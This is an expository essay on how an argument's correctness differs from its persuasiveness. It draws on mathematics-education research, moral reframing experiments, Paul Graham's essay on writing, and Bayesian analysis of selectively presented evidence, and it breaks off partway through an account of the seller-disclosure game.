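# Persuasiveness and correctness: how writing for other readers differs from writing to convince yourself

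## What it means for an argument to be correct and for it to persuade

People judge arguments by both their correctness and their persuasiveness. In philosophy, an argument is a set of statements in which some (the premises) serve as reasons to believe another (the conclusion). Logic and probability theory study how well the premises support the conclusion, while rhetoric studies what persuades an audience. An argument can do well by one standard and badly by the other, and which standard it does better by depends partly on whom its author was trying to convince.

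Evidential support is how much the reasons given raise or lower the probability that the conclusion is true. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A person's odds for the claim after seeing the evidence should equal their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. Suppose a library's staff bicycle rack is empty on 95% of the days when the library is closed and 5% of the days when it is open. An empty rack then has a likelihood ratio of 95/5 = 19 for the claim that the library is closed, so someone who began at even odds should now put the chance that it is closed at 19 in 20. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

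An argument is correct when its premises are true and support its conclusion as strongly as its author says they do. An argument can therefore be correct without making its conclusion certain. "The rack is empty, so the library is probably closed" may be correct, but replacing "probably" with "certainly" would make it incorrect. Persuasiveness is how far an argument moves the belief of a particular audience, whether or not the argument is correct. It can be assessed only once the audience is specified, although the philosopher Chaïm Perelman proposed a "universal audience" of all reasonable people as a standard.

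### Four arguments for one claim

A town library is closed on a Monday for a public holiday, and a man wants to tell his neighbour before she carries her books there. He could try any of the following arguments.

- "The library shuts on public holidays, as you know from the notice on the door, and today is one." The premises are true and the support is strong. The neighbour remembers the notice and stays at home. This argument is correct and it persuades her.
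- "The staff bicycle rack is empty, and on working days it almost never is by this hour, so the library is very probably closed." This is correct too, but she has never noticed the rack and sets off anyway. A colleague who locks up a bicycle there every morning would have turned back.
- "The library never opens on Mondays." It opens on every ordinary Monday, so the argument is incorrect. She normally goes at weekends, finds the idea plausible and stays at home.
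- "I have wanted a book all week and that place is always shut when I want something, so it is certainly closed." This one is incorrect, and she laughs and sets off.

The conclusion is true in all four cases, so its truth doesn't distinguish the good arguments from the bad ones. The man with the theory about Mondays is right today but will be wrong next week. An argument can also strongly support a false conclusion. If the library had opened specially for a book sale and the staff had all come on foot, it would still have been reasonable to conclude from the empty rack that the library was "very probably closed".

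Mathematics offers cleaner cases, because everyone ends up agreeing on the answer. Mark some points on the edge of a disc and join every pair with a straight line. One, two, three, four and five points cut the disc into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, so most people will guess 32 for six points, but the maximum is 31. *Abstraction*, a set of university notes on an introductory book by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, uses his version of this example and suggests that most non-mathematicians would find the mistaken argument from the doubling pattern perfectly convincing.

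Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, in *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, describe a harsher example, which some teachers use to weaken students' trust in checking cases. The expression 1141*n*² + 1 is not a perfect square for any positive whole number *n* below 10²⁵. Students try a few values and soon believe that it never is, but it is a perfect square for some larger *n*. Even someone who had checked every *n* below 10²⁵ would be wrong to conclude that there are no exceptions, though betting on it would be reasonable for someone who knew nothing else. A number theorist would refuse the bet, because the theory of equations of this form (Pell's equation) guarantees exceptions. How strongly evidence supports a claim therefore depends on what else the reader knows.

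### Convincing yourself, a friend and an enemy

In *Toward Comprehensive Perspectives on the Learning and Teaching of Proof*, Harel and Sowder split proving into two processes. Ascertaining is removing one's own doubts about an assertion, and persuading is removing other people's. They treat both as subjective, because they define a proof as whatever establishes the truth of something for a person or a community. For example, some students were asked to prove that the logarithm of a product of any number of factors equals the sum of the factors' logarithms. They worked out log(4 × 3 × 7) and log(4 × 3 × 6), saw that the rule held both times, and stopped there. These students had ascertained the rule, but a mathematician would say they had not proved it.

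Harel and Sowder think that ascertaining and persuading seldom happen separately, because experienced mathematicians, and pupils in classrooms where people talk to one another, are usually thinking about how to convince others while they convince themselves. That seems right, but it depends on other people being around. It also does not hold for every pupil. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, cite a study by Healy and Hoyles in which school students preferred arguments from examples when they wanted to convince themselves, and algebraic arguments when they had to choose one to give their teacher.

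The textbook *Thinking Mathematically* (1982), by John Mason, Leone Burton and Kaye Stacey, advises readers to convince themselves, then a friend, then an enemy. Teachers have adopted this advice, often replacing the enemy with a sceptic, as the mathematics teacher Kaplinsky does in *Levels of Convincing*. *Prove it to me* (2019), from youcubed, describes a mathematics camp where teachers told pupils that convincing yourself is the easiest level and convincing a sceptic the hardest, then had them play the sceptic by questioning one another's explanations. "Sceptic" is probably the better word, because good evidence and answers to their objections can persuade a sceptical reader but may never persuade an enemy.

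Authors reading their own work remember what a vague phrase meant and fill in missing steps without noticing, so they accept things that other readers would not. *Types of Stuck on Proof*, an extract from a textbook on writing proofs, describes the student who keeps finding arguments that seem to establish a result but don't persuade a patient, knowledgeable reader. According to the extract, the student is probably glossing over gaps or writing in a private language, as people do in diaries.

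A friend won't understand the author's private language, but shares much of the author's background and readily trusts the author. Weber and colleagues interviewed eight mathematicians about how they check proofs. Six said that the author's identity affects how they read. One of them presumes that the steps in a mathematician friend's proof are correct and works hard to justify each one, but is less inclined to puzzle over an odd step in a student's proof. So a friend accepts an argument with gaps they can fill, and does part of the author's work by filling them.

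An enemy will not do that work. mathbabe's *Mathematicians know how to admit they're wrong* (2012) describes a sceptical mathematician as someone who checks every explanation for the cases it does not cover and the assumptions behind it, and does the same to their own proofs before anyone else can. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes bases her account of deduction on a dialogue of this kind, between a Prover and a Skeptic. But even an enemy will probably miss an assumption that both sides take for granted.

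### Five questions in one

People can reasonably interpret the question of whether an argument persuades them in at least five ways, as Inglis and Mejia-Ramos show in *How persuaded are you?*. Researchers have often used this question to find out how persuasive an argument is. One study asked participants both whether an argument convinced them and whether it would persuade an enemy.

They start from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme (1958) for arguments. The data are the evidence, the warrant is whatever links the data to the conclusion, such as a rule or an analogy, and the backing is further evidence for the warrant. The qualifier states how certain the conclusion is, and the rebuttal gives the conditions under which it would fail. Their example is a traveller whose last three train journeys ended several hours late, and who concludes that tomorrow's train to the airport is certain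 to be late. A listener could make any of these judgements:

| What the listener judges | Persuaded | Unpersuaded |
|---|---|---|
| The data | "My last few trains were hours late too." | "I doubt that your three trips were that bad." |
| The conclusion | "It will be late, because they are repairing the track near the airport." | "The airport train is the most reliable one there is." |
| The link between them | "Three late trains make another one plausible." | "Those were other lines, so they prove little about this one." |
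| The stated certainty | "Fair enough, if you change 'certain' to 'plausible'." | "Three late trains cannot make it certain." |
| What is admissible in the setting | "Good enough for a chat with friends." | "The finance office will not pay for a taxi on a hunch." |

A person can give opposite answers to different rows without contradiction, for example by finding the link decent but the stated certainty absurd. Three of the rows bear on correctness as defined above: true data, a sound link, and a certainty that matches it. The row about the conclusion does not. The listener who has heard about the track repairs agrees with the traveller because of the repairs, but the traveller may think the argument from the three late trains was convincing.

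The ambiguity can affect how researchers interpret students' answers. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos discuss an interview by Coe and Ruthven (1994) with a 17-year-old who had checked a pattern in six cases. When the interviewer pressed him for a percentage, he put his certainty in the "high nineties". Coe and Ruthven treated this as evidence that students accept examples as proof. But he may only have been estimating how much support six successes gave the conjecture. This is a sensible thing to estimate, and in earlier work Inglis and Mejia-Ramos found research mathematicians reasoning in much the same way.

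### A million sevens in the digits of π

To show that real readers give all five kinds of answer, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos used an argument about the number π from Gowers's *Does mathematics need a philosophy?* (2006). Its conclusion is that there are a million sevens in a row somewhere in the decimal expansion of π. No one has found a pattern in the digits, and they behave like random ones in statistical tests. In a random sequence, a particular string of *k* digits begins at any given place with probability 10⁻ᵏ. The string 137 should therefore turn up at about one place in a thousand, and a million sevens at about one place in 10¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. An endless random sequence has infinitely many places, so the million sevens appear eventually with probability 1. Gowers says that this is not a proof, but that it convinces him and many others.

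Nobody has proved that π is normal, meaning that every string of digits occurs in the long run as often as it would in a random sequence. As Gowers (2023) points out in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, nobody has even ruled out that all the digits beyond some point are 0 or 1. He believes π is normal anyway, because any bias in the digits would need an explanation, and nearly all the explanations he can imagine would produce a bias that showed clearly within the first million digits. Digits that look unbiased are almost certain if π is normal and, in his view, very improbable if it is not, so the likelihood ratio strongly favours normality.

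Evidence that π's digits look random has grown since. In *Can π generate itself?*, Razeto and Rossi (2026) used the 314 trillion digits that a record computation had reached by the end of 2025. They read blocks of digits as coordinates of points in a square and counted how many points fell inside a quarter circle. If the points are random, that share should be close to π/4. With about 22.4 trillion points, they estimated π as 3.14159313, which is within the expected error of the true value. They also counted how often each possible block of seven digits occurred and found no bias. They say that none of this proves π is normal.

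An undergraduate who commented on Gowers's argument objected to the jump from short strings to a string of a million digits. The new digits do little to answer that, because a particular string of fifteen digits should turn up only about 0.3 times in 314 trillion, so direct checking works only for strings of up to about fourteen. A research mathematician worried that some "subtle numerical invariant" might keep this one very long string from occurring. Gowers raises a similar worry himself. The number e to the power π√163 begins 262537412640768743.999999999999, so it looks like a whole number until the thirteenth decimal place, where the nines stop. He replies that this pattern starts early and then breaks, whereas a failure of normality in π would need a pattern that begins only after trillions of digits. That seems a good reply, but it relies on a mathematician's sense of what patterns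 are like, and a reader without that experience has to take it partly on trust.

In their experiment on authority, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos asked 190 research mathematicians and 194 undergraduates to rate from 0 to 100 how far the sevens argument, among others, persuaded them. Among the mathematicians who did not know who had written it, one gave it 0 and doubted that any research mathematician would accept it. Another gave it 100 and wrote that it "completely persuades me that the conjecture is reasonable", which is a weaker conclusion than the one Gowers drew. Participants who saw Gowers's name rated the argument about 8 points higher on average, although the name changed neither the premises nor how well they support the conclusion. Mathematicians rated a picture-based argument by J. E. Littlewood 17 points higher when his name was on it. Naming the source of a formal proof by induction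 did not raise its rating, perhaps because readers had so little doubt about it. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos infer that authority matters only when a reader is already unsure.

One mathematician commented that, as a journal referee, they would recommend rejecting a paper that argued as Gowers did, because it lacked rigour. They thought the same reasoning would be enough for someone who wanted random-looking digits for a casual computer program. Most authors can also rewrite an argument to suit its reader, even when they are the only reader, which raises the question of how a change of reader affects both the argument and its author.

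## How the intended reader shapes an argument

Writers can adapt an argument to its reader by leaving some premises unstated, choosing evidence the reader can use, appealing to the reader's values, and adjusting the tone. Some of these changes affect how well the evidence supports the conclusion, which makes the argument better or worse. Others affect only how readily the reader follows and accepts it. A writer who checks only whether the reader agrees can't tell which kind of change produced the agreement.

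### Premises the reader supplies

An argument can be complete even if its author leaves part of it unstated. In *Rhetoric*, Aristotle called such an argument an enthymeme, a deduction that states fewer premises than a full one would and is usually about matters that could have been otherwise. To show that the athlete Dorieus won a contest whose prize was a crown, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympic games. Everyone knows that the Olympic prize is a crown, so the hearers add that premise themselves.

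Here the omission only shortens the argument, because the missing premise is true and the hearers know it. A stranger who knew nothing of the games would have no reason to believe the claim about the crown until the speaker supplied that premise. It is riskier when a reader supplies the wrong premise. If the man in the library example tells his neighbour only that "it's Monday, so the library is closed", she could complete the argument with the true premise that this Monday is a public holiday, or with the false one that the library never opens on Mondays. She stays at home either way, so if she picks the false premise, neither of them will notice until an ordinary Monday, unless one of them states the missing premise.

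Writers also have to judge which premises a reader will accept. Pragma-dialectics is a theory that models argument as an orderly discussion between two people trying to resolve a disagreement. In this theory, a speaker should expect the listener to accept the premises. *Convincing in Pragma-Dialectics* (Popa, 2024) discusses a puzzle that Krabbe raised about this expectation in 2007. If the listener already accepts every premise, the argument seems hardly necessary, and if she does not, it seems pointless.

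Part of the answer is that people can accept several premises without having put them together. The neighbour knew about the notice on the library door and what day it was. She can also accept a premise on the spot. Popa distinguishes this from having accepted it all along, because the neighbour may be responding to the speaker's charm or authority. If she accepts a premise out of politeness, it supports the conclusion just as well if it is true, but she has less reason to think it is true.

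### Evidence the reader can use

The man chose the notice as evidence for his neighbour, and would have done better to save the bicycle rack for the colleague who parks there. Choosing evidence to suit the reader changes how much support the reader receives. Suppose he also saw that the library's windows were dark, which happens on 80% of closed days and 10% of open ones, a likelihood ratio of 8. If dark windows and empty racks are independent both on closed days and on open days, he can multiply the rack's ratio of 19 by 8 to get 152. Someone who began at even odds should then believe the library is closed with probability 152/153, or just over 99%. If he mentions only the rack, a colleague who began at even odds should stop at 95%.

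When all the evidence points the same way, a writer who presents only the clearest of it leaves the reader somewhat less sure than the writer is, which seems fairly harmless. But leaving out contrary evidence makes readers too sure if they don't know about the omission.

### Appealing to the reader's values

An argument for a policy needs a premise about what matters, and people disagree about that. Moral reframing means arguing for a policy from values that its opponents hold. Most research on it starts from Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In surveys, American liberals put more weight than conservatives on care and fairness, and less on loyalty, authority and purity.

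Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published six experiments on moral reframing in 2015. In one, 93 liberals who favoured same-sex marriage wrote four or five sentences to convince conservatives who opposed it. The researchers told them that conservatives would read their arguments and that effective writers would enter a draw for a $50 bonus. Research assistants who did not know the hypotheses judged that 74% of the arguments appealed to liberal values and 9% to conservative ones, while 34% contradicted a conservative value, for instance with the claim that the readers' religion should play no part in the law. In a matching experiment, 84 conservatives wrote to persuade liberals that English should be the official language of the United States. Of their arguments, 70% appealed to conservative values and 8% to liberal ones.

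The other four experiments, with between 258 and 306 participants each, tested whether reframed arguments persuade people. Participants read a short article and then rated their support for the policy on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Policy | Reframed argument | Comparison article | Target readers | Extra support after the reframed argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | Uninsured people mean more disease (purity) | Health care is a basic right (fairness) | Conservatives | 0.38 |
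| High military spending | The military helps poor people achieve equal standing (fairness) | The military unites the nation (loyalty and authority) | Liberals | 0.52 |
| Same-sex marriage | Gay couples are proud, patriotic Americans (loyalty) | All citizens deserve equal treatment (fairness) | Conservatives | 0.58 |
| English as the official language | Immigrants would face less discrimination (fairness) | A history of wearing ties | Liberals | 0.42 |

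In the marriage experiment some participants read a history of skiing instead. The usual fairness argument moved conservatives no further than the skiing did.

These are moderate effects on a 5-point scale, and participants gave their ratings immediately after reading. The figures for "conservatives" are estimates for someone one standard deviation to the right of the sample's average. Because the samples leaned liberal, that person scores a little under 5 on a scale where 4 is moderate and 7 is very conservative, so the experiments provide little evidence about committed opponents.

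Whether reframing an argument changes how well the evidence supports it depends on what the writer changes. Calling pollution "disgusting" adds a feeling to a fact the reader already knew. But the military article made a new factual claim, that the armed forces reduce inequality. Liberals who read it scored 0.63 higher on a measure of that belief than liberals who read the loyalty article, and the researchers attributed the extra support for military spending to this difference. The experiment did not test whether the claim was true. A writer who favours a policy for one reason but gives readers another is making a second argument, which the writer may never have checked.

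Few people reframe an argument unprompted, partly because thinking of a reframed argument is harder than recognising one. When Feinberg and Willer showed 171 liberals and 105 conservatives pairs of articles from the experiments, 64% of the liberals and 85% of the conservatives recognised the reframed article as the one more likely to persuade opponents. Among those who recognised it, 20% of the liberals and 6% of the conservatives still would not have presented it.

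Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, studied why some people refuse to reframe an argument around their audience's values. They asked 249 American liberals to choose a message to open an environmental workshop for conservatives, and 73% picked the one written around conservative values. They picked it because they expected it to work, while those who refused it wanted to stay true to their own beliefs. Even those who chose the reframed message tended to feel better about the integrity of the other one.

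### Later tests of reframing

Fitting a message to its readers' motives makes it modestly more persuasive on average. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 702 experiments with about 206,000 participants. Some tested moral framing, while others matched messages to personality or cultural values. The average correlation between receiving a matched message and being persuaded was 0.20, equivalent to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations between the groups. Results varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find a correlation above 0.5, or one of −0.2, meaning that the matched message did worse. The average correlation was 0.30 when matched messages were compared with messages that clashed with the reader's motives, but only 0.17 when they were compared with generic messages, so part of the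 apparent benefit of matching comes from clashing messages being less persuasive than generic ones.

Several recent tests of environmental messages have been less encouraging than the early work. Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?*, wrote separate messages about loyalty, authority and purity, and confirmed in a pilot study that most readers could tell them apart. They gave 705 American adults one of these messages or a plain environmental message. None of the three narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives more than the plain one did. In *Green and Good?*, a preregistered experiment with 715 American adults, matching a climate message to the reader's moral concerns did not help, though mismatching it made the message seem less effective. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*,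 an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, reports that Voit and colleagues (2026) repeated a 2016 study of conservative environmental appeals twice and did not bridge the political divide either time.

One possible explanation is that Kim and colleagues changed little beyond the wording. They asked readers to protect nature "as a sign of loyalty to our country", whereas the 2015 articles gave readers new reasons in around 300 words. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found larger effects for shorter messages.

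A better explanation may be that researchers have been guessing readers' values from their politics. In three experiments, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (*Red, blue, and morally alike*, 2026) asked 3,455 participants what they valued. Most liberals and most conservatives named care and compassion. Climate messages based on a person's actual top value helped modestly across the political spectrum, but those based on a wrong guess backfired among moderates and conservatives.

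In *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, a field experiment on abortion, 52 canvassers for Planned Parenthood of Northern New England listened for the values that each of 1,034 voters expressed and tailored their appeals to those values. The conversations greatly increased voters' interest in taking action, and some evidence suggested that they also changed voters' views on policy.

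Guessing what will persuade other readers sometimes works. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 ways of encouraging climate advocacy on 31,324 American residents. An appeal to the purity of the country's landscapes was among the most effective, and it had positive effects even among Republicans. But it also asked participants to write about whether America's natural treasures should be kept pure and sacred. Some of its effect may come from the writing, since writers can come to believe what they argue.

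### Tone, and two paragraphs about unions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* explains that Books I and II of Aristotle's work on rhetoric deal with what to say and Book III with how to say it. As that division suggests, tone mostly affects only how an argument is received, but a writer who softens "certainly" to "perhaps" out of politeness has changed the claim. And if sneering authors leave out contrary evidence more often than civil ones, a sneer gives readers some reason to trust the rest of the argument less.

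In *Persuade xor Discover*, the programmer and essayist Paul Graham (2009) thinks tone does more damage than this to the writer. He gives two versions of a paragraph from an earlier essay on labour unions. In the published version, he writes that people who credit heroic organisers with creating the labour movement cannot easily explain why unions are shrinking now. The best they can do is imagine that the early organisers had a courage their successors lack: "Our ancestors were giants."

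Graham wrote one version of his argument to please readers who like unions. He opens it by praising the early organisers' heroic sacrifices, doubts that today's leaders would shrink from an employer's hired thugs, and concludes that the decline of unions cannot be their fault, so "the cause must be external". Graham says that both versions make the same point and that he believes every word of the friendlier one, but he still prefers the one that offends.

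His argument starts with mistaken readers, who resist a plain statement of the truth. A writer who wants to please them has to add padding so that the truth doesn't clash with their misconceptions. In the union paragraph, the praise is padding because it doesn't matter how brave the leaders were, only that the early and present ones were equally brave.

A writer who has worked hard on a flattering but unnecessary sentence starts to mistake it for part of the idea, and Graham says this is how you start "to lie to yourself". Graham cuts his drafts to the fewest words partly because he thinks he can't know what the ideas are until he has done so. Writing a friendlier paragraph reminded him of school essays, where he had to sound sincere about pious things to get a good grade and did it by a kind of method acting.

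The padding also affects which ideas the writer has. Graham wants essays to discover surprising things, but the further a conclusion is from what readers believe, the more effort goes into persuading them, until none is left for thinking. He worries that he would begin to avoid such ideas without noticing. To him, a surprising idea first feels like "a slight stirring of discomfort", which is easy to ignore.

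Graham's two paragraphs don't fit this account as well as he suggests. His conclusion depends on the premise that union leaders have not become worse. The offensive version mocks the opposite view but leaves readers to supply the premise, which makes it an enthymeme that union supporters would struggle to complete. The friendlier version states both the premise and the conclusion, and its remark about thugs gives a small reason for the premise. So some of what Graham calls padding is part of the argument, and cutting to the fewest words removed it.

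Both versions also have the same gap. Equal courage does not show that the cause is external, because leaders could be as brave as before but worse at organising or bargaining. The friendlier paragraph says there is no reason to think present leaders are "somehow inferior", but it discusses only their courage.

Graham supports the later steps of his argument with introspection, and he presents the last one as a worry. Introspection is weak evidence about a bias that is supposed to be unconscious, although experiments in which people argue for a position on request lend some support to the idea that writers come to believe their own spin. His starting assumption, that the reader is the one who is mistaken, probably needs the most defense. When readers resist a conclusion, they sometimes know something the writer does not, and a writer who treats all resistance as misconception loses that information.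 Surprising conclusions are also less likely, on average, to be true than ones that fit what informed people already know.

### The perfectly unbiased reader

Graham writes to persuade "a hypothetical perfectly unbiased reader" rather than his actual readers. This removes one source of distortion, because a reader with no misconceptions to protect doesn't need flattering. But the writer still has to decide what this imagined reader believes.

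The empty rack should bring a reader who began at 50% to 95%, but a reader who began at 5% only to 50%. Being unbiased doesn't settle which of them is right, because two fair-minded people with different experience can start from different beliefs. The writer has to choose a starting point, and their own will usually feel neutral to them.

An imagined reader can also raise only the objections that the writer can think of, so the reader of the union paragraph did not ask about organising skill. Writers rarely notice their own biases. Those who lean towards a conclusion tend to imagine that a fair person would lean the same way, and may then count that imagined agreement as confirmation.

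Graham's essay also had real readers, and he thanks two people for reading drafts. He notes that an earlier version opened with an explanation of why people dislike the journalist Michael Arrington, which he later decided was mistaken. He doesn't say what changed his mind, but writing for an unbiased reader evidently hadn't stopped him from using that opening.

Asking whether a sentence would be needed if no reader had to be soothed works best as a check on padding. Writers who ask this will find most of their flattery but few of their errors, which a reader who disagrees is much better at finding.

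### Persuading some people and convincing everyone

In *The New Rhetoric* (1958), Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca develop the idea of a universal audience, which resembles Graham's reader but is worked out in more detail. They call an argument persuasive if it is meant to be valid only for a particular audience, and convincing if it is meant to gain the assent of every rational being. Harel and Sowder's term "persuading" covers both kinds of argument.

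A campaigner for longer library hours can tell a meeting of parents that their children will have somewhere to go after school. To convince everyone in town, including people without children, she needs a reason that does not depend on being a parent. That reason may have better evidence behind it, or it may only appeal to more people. Her argument to the parents could be correct, while her argument to the whole town could rest on an optimistic guess that longer hours would reduce crime.

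Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca knew that speakers never meet this audience but construct it from what they know of other people, and that the result varies between cultures and even between individuals. They also observed that a person deliberating alone often treats himself as its representative, a habit that makes Graham's reader unreliable.

Epistemic theorists of argument object to defining a good argument by whether people accept it. John Biro and Harvey Siegel hold that a good argument is one that gives good reason to believe its conclusion, whatever an audience thinks of it. Alvin Goldman judges practices of arguing by how well they lead people to true beliefs. The library example supports their view, since the neighbour accepted the mistaken argument about Mondays but not the correct one about the rack.

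Popa finds a related weakness in pragma-dialectics, whose founders define arguing as an attempt to convince "a rational judge". Their conditions for successful convincing require the listener to accept the premises and conclusion afterwards, but do not require the argument to cause that acceptance, so the conditions could be met even if she changed her mind because she liked the speaker's voice.

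The usual reply is that the universal audience is an ideal standard, so counting how many people actually agree cannot refute it. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca said that its agreement is a matter of right, not of fact. An audience of all reasonable people would include the librarian, who knows about ordinary Mondays, and it would reject the neighbour's favourite argument.

Appealing to an ideal audience answers the objection about gullible audiences but raises other problems. If the ideal audience knows all the relevant facts and reasons without error, it will accept exactly the arguments that support their conclusions, and the epistemic theorists can fairly say that arguments are being judged by their standard. If the audience is only what the speaker imagines, it shares the speaker's blind spots. For example, a speaker who expects the number of regions of the disc to go on doubling would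 imagine every reasonable person agreeing.

The universal audience seems to add little as a definition of good argument. It is more useful as a reason to ask who would refuse each premise, and why. Asking this helps writers find premises that only their own circle accepts, but not mistakes that everyone they can imagine would make. Popa suggests basing the resolution of disagreements on how people interact with the evidence, rather than on how they talk to each other, as the older theory does. The neighbours can easily check the evidence by walking to the library and trying the door. People who disagree about why unions declined can't check so directly, and have to depend much more on which evidence the other side has chosen to show them.

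## What a reader can learn from one-sided evidence

Readers of an argument usually see only the evidence its writer chose to show them. If the writer chose it based on which conclusion it favours, the evidence is filtered, and readers may end up believing something false even if every item is true. How much they can learn from filtered evidence depends on how much they know about how the writer chose it.

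### Two boxes and two lists

In *The Bottom Line*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines two sealed boxes at an auction, one of which contains a diamond. The boxes carry signs that bear on which one it is. For example, boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have a blue stamp. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins the bidding. The arguer writes "therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with signs that favour B and leaves out any that favour A. A curious inquirer instead lists the signs on both boxes and weighs them before writing at the bottom that B has an 85% chance of holding the diamond.

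Different signs would have changed the number the inquirer wrote but not the arguer's conclusion, which depended only on who paid. So the arguer's conclusion is evidence about the owners' bids, and it is evidence about the diamond only if owners whose boxes are more likely to contain it tend to bid more. In *Rationalization*, a follow-up on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes the inquirer as reasoning forward from evidence to a conclusion, and the arguer as reasoning backward from a conclusion to evidence for it.

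The signs on the arguer's list are more useful to a reader than the conclusion below them, because the arguer did not make them up. Box B, for example, does have a blue stamp. A reader who can't inspect the boxes has to work out how much the list is worth as evidence, given how the arguer compiled it.

### Four signs out of ten

Suppose the diamond is equally likely to be in A or B, and each of ten signs independently points to the right box with probability 0.6. A sign pointing to B is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the diamond is in B as if it is in A. The arguer shows four signs, all pointing to B. A reader who takes them at face value multiplies even odds by 1.5 four times and gets odds of about 5 to 1, or a probability of about 84%, that the diamond is in B.

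Now suppose the reader knows that there were ten signs and that the arguer showed every one that pointed to B. The other six must point to A. Four of them cancel the four for B, which leaves two for A, so the odds for B are 1/1.5² = 0.44 to 1 and the probability is about 31%. This reader has learned as much from the one-sided list as the inquirer did from the full one.

Readers who take such lists at face value go badly wrong. An arguer whose client's box is empty will have four signs to show on average, so a list of four is typical of an empty box. Suppose the arguer works on many such auctions and half of the clients' boxes hold diamonds. A reader who took every list at face value would be 86% sure, on average, that the client's box held the diamond, and 82% sure even when it was empty. A reader who allowed for the missing signs would average 50%, which matches the share of boxes that hold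 diamonds.

The same four signs can also support a figure in between. If the arguer has room for only four signs and shows four whenever at least four point to B, the reader learns that at least four of the ten do. That happens 95% of the time if B holds the diamond and 62% of the time if it does not, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.5.

| How the arguer chose the four signs | What the reader learns | Probability that B holds the diamond |
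|---|---|---|
| Picked four of the ten at random | Four signs favour B, and the rest could go either way | 84% |
| Had room for four and picked ones that favour B | At least four signs favour B | 60% |
| Showed every sign that favours B | Four signs favour B and six favour A | 31% |

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, on the same website, Yudkowsky makes the point with a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails by two to one. A speaker flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker decided beforehand to report those three flips, the chance that the coin favours heads is 89%. If the speaker reported every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance is 6%.

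The Monty Hall problem has the same structure. A contestant picks the first of three doors, one of which hides money, and the host opens the second to reveal an empty room. If the host always opens an empty room that the contestant did not pick, the contestant should switch, because the third door has a two-in-three chance of hiding the money. If the host always opens the second door whatever is behind it, the two remaining doors are equally good. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, switching always loses. Like the contestant, the reader of a filtered list has to ask how likely they were to see this evidence under each hypothesis.

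### When nobody has counted the signs

Outside puzzles, readers rarely know how much evidence the writer had to choose from. When a writer lists every sign favouring B, what a reader can conclude from a list of four depends heavily on how many signs there were in total.

| Signs in total | Signs for A that the arguer left out | Probability that B holds the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 84% |
| 6 | 2 | 69% |
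| 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 6 | 31% |
| 12 | 8 | 16% |

A reader who does not know the total has to weigh these cases by how probable they are, which depends partly on the length of the list. Suppose the reader thought beforehand that four signs and ten signs were equally likely. If there were four, all of them would point to B 13% of the time if the diamond is in B and 3% of the time if it is in A. If there were ten, exactly four would point to B 11% of the time if the diamond is in B and 25% of the time if it is in A. A list of four therefore makes it about 70% likely that there were ten signs. Weighting 84% and 31% accordingly gives about a 47% chance that the diamond is in B, so the list counts slightly against B. A simple average would give 57%, because it ignores the length of the list.

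The economist Paul Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has the lower projected lifetime cost. The customer can check the chart but doesn't know how many other charts the salesman left at the office. Anyone in this position has to rely on general knowledge, such as how much evidence usually exists on such a question. Four favourable studies are fairly strong evidence if only five exist, but very weak evidence if there are hundreds.

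A second arguer can save the reader from guessing what the first left out. If the owner of box A also hires someone, that person will list the six signs for A, and the reader will have all ten. Yudkowsky notes that courts rely on this idea because two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased one, and he thinks two such arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer. The method works less well when a question has more than two possible answers. A sign that pointed to a third box would help neither arguer, so neither would mention it.

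Readers shouldn't ignore a list of evidence just because they know it is filtered. Suppose a supporter of box A already knows the six signs for A and is 92% sure that A holds the diamond. On hearing the four signs for B, this person should drop to 69%, even if the arguer is biased, because there are no further signs for A to offset the signs for B. Yudkowsky observes that people who care enough about a question to be annoyed by a contrary argument probably already know their own side's best arguments. The people who should discount the evidence heavily are those hearing about a question for the first time, and from one side only.

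### Why a seller might hide nothing

So far the arguer has followed a fixed rule. Economists have studied writers who expect the reader to be suspicious and choose what to show accordingly. In their disclosure game, the writer may withhold information but not lie.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) uses boxes of apples to explain what buyers can learn from a seller's claims. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. The seller can state the exact number, make a vaguer true statement such as "at least three", or leave the box unlabelled. Lying is pointless because the label is a guarantee and the buyer can count the apples afterwards. Buyers pay more for a box they expect to hold more apples.

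Suppose every number is equally likely, and buyers begin by treating an unlabelled box as an average one with 50 apples.

1. Every seller with more than 50 apples does better by stating the number. That leaves boxes with 0 to 50 apples unlabelled, and they hold 25 on average.
2. Once buyers realise this, they pay for only 25 apples, so the sellers with 26 to 50 label their boxes too. The remaining boxes hold 12.5 on average.
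3. Sellers with 13 to 25 apples now have a reason to label theirs. The same reasoning then repeats, and the average falls to 6, then 3, then 1.5, then 0.5.
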